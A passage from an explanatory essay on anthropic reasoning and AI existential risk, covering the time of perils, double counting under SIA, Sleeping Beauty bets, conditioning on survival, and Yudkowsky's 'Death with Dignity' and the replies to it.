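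0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*,

compared with 0.1*v* if the risk never falls. The result depends on how soon the risk falls and how far:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Value of the cut if later risk is 1% | Value of the cut if later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and the other only after a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

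### Why an aligned superintelligence might end the danger

The risk would have to fall by a factor of thousands, and many people worried about AI think an aligned superintelligence would make that happen. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) sets out their reasoning. An aligned system would not itself threaten humanity, and it might be capable enough to prevent engineered pandemics, defeat any misaligned system built later, and help people settle other planets so that no single disaster could kill everyone.

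Bernard breaks this case into 18 premises and finds all of them controversial. The AI might be unable to prevent a war between great powers, for example, or might need more surveillance than people would accept. It would also have to stay aligned indefinitely. If it simply obeyed its developers, a malicious group could take control of it. And nobody can rule out dangers we haven't thought of.

Thorstad criticises other proposed causes of the fall in risk, such as growing wisdom and settlements in space, but leaves AI for another occasion. He also raises a general problem for pessimists, who think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the danger to shrink. Carlsmith largely agrees that longtermism needs a time of perils, but finds one plausible, especially because of what advanced AI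 might do.

Another critic, Michael Nielsen (2025), argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the system itself escapes control. He adds that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, the risk could stay high even after alignment succeeds.

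Even a small probability that the risk will fall can make a large difference. Someone who gives it a 1% chance of falling after this century should value the 10% cut at about

0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v* ≈ 2.1*v*,

which is 21 times its value if the risk never falls. But the probability could be much smaller. To illustrate, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 75% chance of being true, they are all true with probability 0.56%, and if each has a 50% chance, the figure is 0.00038%. With the first figure the cut is worth about 1.2*v*, and with the second it is worth barely more than 0.1*v*. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, since the premises are related and some may be unnecessary.

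People can disagree about all of this without any theory of observers. The argument gives a reason to care about safe futures but no reason to expect one.

### Counting the same people twice

The trouble starts when the number of future people raises both the value of a future and its probability. In the earlier example, the saved history has 10,000 people, the doomed history has 100, and each has a probability of one half. If every life is equally valuable, the saved history's share of the expected value is

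0.5 × 10,000 / (0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

Now suppose a planner accepts Karlin's premise that futures with more observers are more likely to be ours, and therefore gives the saved history a *probability* of 100/101. When she goes on to multiply by the number of people, its share becomes

(100 × 100) / (100 × 100 + 1 × 1) = 10,000/10,001.

The increase from 99% to 99.99% matters because it raises the ratio between the two histories from 100:1 to 10,000:1. Since the saved history has only 100 times as many people, each person in it now counts 100 times as much as a person in the doomed history. The planner would let 99 people suffer in the doomed history to spare one person the same suffering in the saved one, even though the two histories are equally likely.

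The mistake is easy to make because 100/101 can be either the saved history's share of the expected value or the probability of being in that history. A person can correctly conclude that 99% of the expected value lies in the saved history, and then mistakenly infer a 99% chance of being in it.

### Assuming survival and then citing it

Double counting can also happen without any counting of people. A planner might reasonably begin by setting aside the futures in which humanity dies, because a plan for the distant future can pay off only if people get there. In the easy-or-hard example, alignment is easy with probability 0.9 *given* survival. If she then uses 0.9 as her forecast, the chance of survival becomes

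0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

up from 0.5. She could now assume survival again, which would raise the probability that alignment is easy to about 0.99 and the chance of survival to about 0.89. By repeating this she could become almost certain that alignment is easy without learning anything about it.

The same mistake can seem to prove that the time of perils will end. Suppose she gives a 1% probability to the risk falling after this century and 99% to its staying at 20% forever. If it stays at 20%, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is about one in five billion. So if humanity lasts that long, the risk almost certainly fell. If she treats this as evidence that the risk will actually fall, she will value the 10% cut at 200*v* instead of 2.1*v*.

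But humanity can't last 100 centuries without surviving this one, so her assumption already guarantees survival this century, and reducing this century's risk is worth nothing. She gets 200*v* only by assuming survival when she estimates the later risks but not when she estimates the present one.

### Choosing for all the copies at once

The subtlest form of double counting comes from combining SIA with the idea that all of a person's copies choose together. Suppose Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that loses £3 on heads and wins £1 on tails.

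She has the same evidence at every waking, so we can assume she always makes the same choice. If she always accepts, she loses £3 after heads and wins £2 in total after tails. Over many runs her average result is

0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5,

a loss of 50p per run. But suppose she uses SIA, which gives tails a probability of two thirds, and also counts the winnings from both tails wakings, because her choice now settles what she does at the other one. The bet then appears to be worth

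1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 ≈ +0.33.

The extra waking has made tails more probable and has also doubled the prize, so a losing bet looks like a good one.

Beauty can avoid the mistake by letting the extra waking count only once:

| Probability of tails | Winnings she counts | Apparent value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | This waking only | −£0.33 |
| 1/2 | Both wakings | −£0.50 |
| 2/3 | Both wakings | +£0.33 |
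| 1/2 | This waking only | −£1.00 |

The top two rows both lead to good decisions. Their figures differ because one is an average per waking and the other an average per run. Beauty would also reject this bet using the method in the last row, but that method ignores the extra waking and would sometimes lead her to reject a good bet. If heads lost only £1.50, accepting would gain her an average of 25p per run, yet this method would value the bet at −25p. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that the probability Beauty should use therefore depends on her decision theory. On this view, she should use two thirds if she counts only what her present choice causes, and one half if she treats that choice as evidence about her other choices.

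Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory goes further and drops the question of how probable tails is for somebody who has just woken. Beauty keeps the coin's ordinary probability of one half and asks which choice would have the best results if every linked copy of her made it. For a ticket that pays £1 on tails, she should pay up to 67p if she cares about her total winnings, and up to 50p if she cares about the average per waking. She can therefore bet as if she were using SIA or SSA, although she uses neither.

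This matters for the survival argument when simulations are involved. In the earlier example, 1,000 people in the saved history have our evidence, 900 of them simulated, against 100 in the doomed history. If everyone with this evidence does a neighbour a favour worth one unit, the expected total is

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550.

Using SIA's probability of 0.91 for the saved history and also adding up the favours of all the copies would give about 918. Without simulations, each history has 100 people who face the choice before superintelligence. Armstrong's method then makes no adjustment for the 9,900 who come later, except that their lives are part of what is at stake.

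### When the same fact may count twice

A defender can correctly reply that probability and value have separate roles, so one fact may properly affect both. For example, a large ship may be more likely than a small one to survive a storm, and it also carries more passengers. Its size should count both in the forecast and in the number of lives at stake.

A large population could likewise have two real roles. People living on many planets would be more numerous and harder to wipe out. Thorstad accepts that spreading out would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth. Whether he is right depends on whether settling other planets would causally reduce the risk from a superintelligence.

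The reply also works for someone who doesn't know whether she lives before or after superintelligence. Under SIA she may give the saved history a probability of 0.99 and still value its larger population, provided she counts only the effects of her own choice. If she also counts the effects of everyone else's matching choices, she makes the same mistake as Beauty.

One can check a forecast of survival by imagining that the later lives are worth nothing. The large ship would be just as seaworthy if its passengers didn't matter. If the forecast loses its support once nobody cares about the future, it wasn't a forecast, because it depended on how much the future matters. Karlin's premise passes this check because it is about observers, not value. It still fails, because later people add no probability for anyone who knows she lives before superintelligence. The defender has shown that population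 could count twice, but still needs a reason for it to affect the probability in this case.

### Whether so much could depend on us

Other writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a large future. The more people there will be, the stranger it seems that their fate should depend on the few alive now.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, turns this into a relative of the Doomsday Argument. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference that any of their available actions would make to the total value of history. In his example, humanity will total 100 billion people if it dies out during the time of perils and 100 trillion if it survives. The ten billion people who live during the perils are the most important in either case. Under SSA, the chance of being one of them is one in ten if humanity dies out and one in 10,000 if it survives. Someone who began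 95% confident of survival should therefore drop to about 1.9% after learning that they are among the most important people.

SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday Argument, but Mogensen thinks it can't also cancel this one. He argues that a person first learns that she is "here now", and that this uses up the boost SIA gives to larger populations. Learning later that she is important is new evidence, and using SIA again to cancel it would be double counting. Unlike the charges above, this one is about using one principle to cancel two pieces of evidence.

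Carlsmith's shorter way of applying SIA, which counts only people with the same evidence, doesn't produce this result. Ten billion people live during the perils in either history, so confidence in survival stays at 95%. Mogensen's conclusion therefore depends on taking the evidence in stages, which seems to me a good reason to be wary of it. Mogensen himself leans instead towards doubting that we have much influence. Perhaps we can do no more about today's risks than a herd of triceratops could about an approaching asteroid. This would remove the argument for doom but also make efforts to reduce the risk less valuable.

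MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, also doubts that the present is so special. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising this to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the person were among them than if not. The equivalent factor for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance may be about three.

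Very unlikely things happen. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically improbable, yet people rightly believe what they see when the cards are dealt. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which is better explained by nobody having shuffled it. He thinks the hinge claim is likewise better explained by a mistake in our reasoning, perhaps because present events seem more important than distant ones. He applies this argument to the view that the first superintelligence will settle the whole future. If he is right, altruists should usually invest their money for later generations to spend. At a 5% real return, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

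Under MacAskill's prior, a future with ten times as many people is ten times less likely to have us among its million most influential members. The extra people raise the stakes and lower the probability by the same factor, so they hardly change the expected value before we consider other evidence. This reduction in probability is too large if we already know that we live early, on a single planet and before any superintelligence, because people in that position aren't a random sample of everyone who will ever live. MacAskill acknowledges that being early may matter, but replies that it would plausibly make people in the next few centuries as influential as we are.

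Tomasik finds a similar cancellation with simulations, where it is better founded because simulated people could share our evidence. He compares replacing lawns with gravel, which might soon spare insects some suffering, with spreading the idea that future civilisations shouldn't simulate suffering ecosystems. Replacing lawns helps in every simulated copy of our world, while spreading the idea has its main effect only if our world has a long future, which few simulated worlds are likely to have.

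Suppose the future holds a million people for every person alive now, and one in 1,000 of them is a simulated person who thinks it is our century. There are then 1,000 simulated people for each original, so the chance of being an original is one in 1,001. The expected number of future people at stake, for each person alive now, is

1,000,000 / 1,001 ≈ 999.

If the future is ten times larger and the same share of it goes to simulations, the figure is 10,000,000 / 10,001, or about 1,000. A larger future no longer makes long-term work more valuable. The value of that work depends instead on the share of the future that goes to simulating people like us.

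This reasoning uses SSA, with people who think they live on Earth before space settlement as the reference class. It also works without a probability of being simulated. The forum post *[Link] How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* quotes Tomasik's suggestion that people should instead ask how many copies they are choosing for and what fraction of them are simulated. Multiplying that number by that fraction gives the number of simulated copies, without counting them again in the probabilities.

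Tomasik also allows for the difficulty of influencing distant events and for future experiences that may be more intense than ours. His rough estimate still puts long-term work several orders of magnitude ahead. The advantage depends heavily on the number of simulations, and if nobody ever runs any, the reduction he describes disappears.

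## When to act as if humanity will survive

A planner who compares her options only in the futures where humanity survives can choose badly even if she avoids double counting, because she leaves out how much each option raises the chance of survival.

### How the ranking reverses

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival, and a surviving future is worth 1 and extinction 0. Action A raises the chance of survival to 60%. Action B leaves it at 50% but makes a surviving future 5% better.

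| Action | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.525 |

A is better overall, but B is better given survival. Across 1,000 such histories, A saves 100 civilisations that would die under B. The value given survival is the average value of the surviving histories, and these extra survivors don't raise it because they are no better off than the others.

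B would have to make surviving futures more than 20% better to beat A overall. If we assume survival, any improvement is enough for B to beat A. Under the same assumption, a third plan that cut the chance of survival from 50% to 1% would beat them both if it made the surviving future 6% better.

Conditioning on survival can even make a rescue look harmful. If the 100 extra civilisations survived badly damaged and were worth only 0.7 each, the average value of a surviving history would fall from 1 to 0.95. A would then look worse than doing nothing, although it would raise the expected value from 0.50 to 0.57. Similarly, judging surgeons only by the health of their surviving patients would give them a reason to turn away the most seriously ill.

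### Plans that pay off only if people survive

Ranking options by their value given survival is correct when none of them changes the chance of survival and everything at stake depends on surviving. The chance of survival then multiplies every option's value by the same number, so it can't change their order.

Suppose a saver thinks humanity has a 50% chance of survival. One fund will turn £100 into £180 over 30 years, and another will turn it into £150. She can ignore the risk of extinction when she chooses between them, because it halves the expected value of both. But the risk matters when she decides whether to save at all, because she can enjoy money now whether or not humanity survives. If a pound is equally useful to her at any date, the funds have expected values of £90 and £75, so she would do better to spend the £100 today.

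Miller and Turchin describe an investor with a harder choice. If superintelligence is deadly, AI will probably become very powerful soon, and shares in a company such as Microsoft would do extremely well if humanity got lucky and survived. If the fear of superintelligence is mistaken, that may be because AI will reach only human level in several important areas, in which case the shares would do less well. The investor can enjoy the returns only if humanity survives, so he needs to know how likely each case is given survival.

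With their figures of 0.1 for a mistaken fear and 1/128 for a lucky escape, the ordinary calculation attributes about 93% of survival to a mistaken fear. Suppose AI shares grow tenfold after a lucky escape but only keep their value if the fear was mistaken, while a broad fund doubles either way. Given survival, the AI shares multiply the investor's money by an average of

0.07 × 10 + 0.93 × 1 ≈ 1.6,

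so the broad fund is better. A believer in quantum immortality who follows each path forward would expect a lucky escape with probability 0.9, and for him the AI shares would average 9.1. Miller and Turchin point out that a believer who gives up on estimating these probabilities has almost no way to choose a strategy.

They give a similar example about reputation. A status-conscious man will publicly support people who warn about AI, but only if later generations will think him wise for it. Those generations would admire the warnings if humanity had obviously escaped by luck, but laugh at them if the danger had never been real. Nobody will remember him if humanity dies, so he too should use the probabilities given survival. Those give him a 93% chance of looking foolish, so he should keep quiet, whereas a believer who follows each path forward should speak up.

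Both examples assume that the person has no influence on whether humanity survives. That is nearly true of a small private investor, but a large fund's investments might speed up dangerous research. If the status-conscious man's warning could change government policy, its effect on survival would matter far more than his reputation. He would miss that effect by assuming that humanity survives.

Work on the quality of the future often meets the conditions better. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves much more attention, alongside efforts to prevent extinction. If one project would make a surviving future 3% better and another 5%, and neither affects survival, a planner can choose between them by comparing those percentages.

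To compare such a project with one that prevents extinction, she has to include the chance of survival again. If that chance is 50%, raising it by one percentage point is worth as much as making the surviving future 2% better. At 90%, the same increase is worth a 1.1% improvement, and at 10% it is worth a 10% improvement. The case for improving the future is therefore stronger for people who think humanity will probably survive.

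### Working where effort matters

People often concentrate on the worlds where their work could change the outcome. This is easy to confuse with assuming survival, but it leads to very different priorities. Consider three equally likely worlds:

| World | Chance of survival | Increase from effort | Weight given survival | Weight by effect of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.99 | 0.001 | 66% | 2% |
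| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.05 | 33% | 96% |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% | 2% |

A planner who assumed survival would prepare mainly for the safe world, where her work makes a difference only 1 time in 1,000. If she weighted each world by how much difference her work makes there, she would concentrate almost entirely on the undecided world.

She would still believe that each world had a probability of one third, and her calculation would need to include those probabilities. If the undecided world instead had a probability of 1%, the safe one 10% and the nearly hopeless one 89%, about 60% of the expected benefit of her work would come from the nearly hopeless world. It would then be a mistake to plan only for the undecided world because effort achieves the most there.

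She also can't judge from the weights whether the work is worth the effort. In the table, effort raises the chance of survival by an average of about 1.7 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only a thousandth as much in every world, the weights would be the same, but she would have far less reason to do the work.

If survival is extremely unlikely, acting as if it will happen becomes a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens something unimaginably bad unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but a large enough threat can outweigh any small probability in an expected-value calculation. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, says that promises of a wonderful future raise the same problem if the chance of reaching it is small enough. He doesn't think every small probability raises this problem. A short car journey has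 about a one in 100 million chance of a serious crash, and people are still right to wear a seatbelt.

Speyer also argues that even people facing near-certain doom could lose their last opportunity to enjoy life, as well as their commitment to the truth, by forcing themselves to be optimistic. But he doubts that the odds of survival are so low, because so much is still unknown.

### Yudkowsky's warning

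In "Death with Dignity" (2022), Yudkowsky argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should still do what they could without pretending that success was likely. He posted it on 1 April and left some doubt about how serious he was. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, reports that he had said basically the same things on other days.

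In part of the post, Yudkowsky warns about convenient assumptions. He imagines a questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption, and that they set aside each new unpleasant fact for the same reason. After five independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about one in 3,000.

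Yudkowsky also thinks most surviving worlds will be ones where something unexpectedly goes right and people are ready to take advantage of it. They will be ready only if they have kept paying attention to the world as it is. Someone who has relied entirely on one favourite plan may miss the real opportunity.

The questioner also overlooks the harm that a failed scheme can do. Suppose the scheme has a 5% chance of being sound, in which case it raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If it is unsound, it lowers that chance by two points, perhaps by taking money and people away from better work. Its expected effect is

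0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9 percentage points.

Someone who assumes the scheme is sound sees only the 20-point gain. The argument that "we're dead anyway" would justify that assumption only if humanity had no chance of surviving when the scheme was unsound.

In place of hope, Yudkowsky suggests trying to earn "dignity", which he measures by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if they only rise from one in a million to two in a million. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads this as a remedy for a psychological problem. When no action has a decent chance of success, people often do nothing instead of choosing the best action available.

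Log odds may help with motivation, but they can be a poor guide to priorities. A pessimist might assign 90% probability to the nearly hopeless world and 10% to the undecided one. The undecided world would then account for about 85% of the expected increase in survival from her work. If she counted bits of dignity instead, about 81% of the benefit would seem to come from the nearly hopeless world. Yudkowsky said in the comments that absolute probabilities are what count in the long run, and that log odds are a short-term guide for when the chance of success is very low.

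*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questions Yudkowsky's premise that humanity is almost certainly doomed. It argues that some of his earlier confident beliefs about technology were wrong and that others look overconfident in hindsight. His warning about convenient assumptions applies however likely survival is. But if he is also overconfident about doom, we are more likely to live in a world where effort can make a large difference.

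### Playing to your outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends the same strategy as Yudkowsky but calls his wording depressing. "Dying with dignity" usually brings to mind a terminally ill patient who has accepted death. The post instead suggests "playing to your outs", an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An "out" is a card that could still win the game, and a player who is far behind should plan for drawing one, even if that is unlikely.

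The post distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for humanity to survive, so this differs from the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, although it may sound similar. If survival requires four independent things that each have a 30% chance, its probability is about 0.8%. Raising one of those chances to 40% would raise the total to about 1.1%. Someone can sensibly work on one of the four without believing the others will happen. She can also compare ways of doing her part by assuming the others succeed, provided her work doesn't affect them and has no value without them.

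Several commenters think the comparison with a card game is dangerous. Magic players can often work out which cards would save them, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who believes there is no other hope could do something drastic to buy time and ruin an approach she had never heard of. Humanity might also survive because the situation is less desperate than it looks, in which case ordinary caution is usually better than a gamble.

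Landfish, who wrote the post, replies that having too few people trying to come up with good plans is a bigger problem than having people come up with dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had told Landfish that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were hurting their motivation. One commenter answers that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so even if the post encouraged most readers to do useful work, a few who felt driven to desperate measures could do more harm than the others did good.

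### When only your own future counts

Someone who cares only about her own future experiences may have a better reason to assume survival if she accepts big-world immortality and so expects that some copy of her will always continue. Death would then be no loss to her, and her only worry would be living badly. It might seem that she should choose B over A, since B makes the surviving future better.

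But the survival she is counting on is her own, not humanity's. If AI killed everyone else, she would still expect to continue, perhaps badly injured or alone. Suppose that life would be worth −1 to her, while life in a surviving civilisation would be worth 1, or 1.05 under B. If she follows each path forward, the two actions are worth

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20

B: 0.5 × 1.05 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.025,

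so she should choose A even for purely selfish reasons. She gets a different answer if she pools all of her surviving copies. If only one copy in a million survives a disaster, the unlucky survivors hardly affect the average, and B wins by about 1.05 to 1.00. Her choice therefore depends on how she counts her successors, and believers in immortality don't agree about that.

Miller and Turchin offer her some hope with "generalized quantum immortality", the idea that she was probably born in a world where people will learn to extend life during her lifetime. Endless ageing would then be unlikely. They suggest that her interest in life extension, or a contract to have her body frozen after death, might be an early sign of this, but admit that either could have an ordinary explanation. They also concede that the idea doesn't rule out worlds of extreme suffering. She would have to take those worlds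 very seriously, because she doesn't expect death to end her suffering in them.

None of this reasoning applies to an impartial longtermist, who cares about everyone's future and not just her own. In a big world with many civilisations like ours, A's 60% and B's 50% could be the shares of those civilisations that survive. For every 1,000 of them, A would produce 600 units of value and B would produce 525. The people in the 100 civilisations that only A would save don't benefit from similar people being alive elsewhere.

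A defender might reply that in a big enough world, some humans will survive somewhere whatever we do. Some people might only want humanity to exist somewhere, just as they might want pandas not to die out without caring how many there are. They could take survival for granted and choose B. But longtermists usually care about how many people get to live and how well their lives go. If everyone in our position makes the same choice, as anthropic decision theory supposes, choosing B would mean that 100 fewer civilisations survive in every 1,000.
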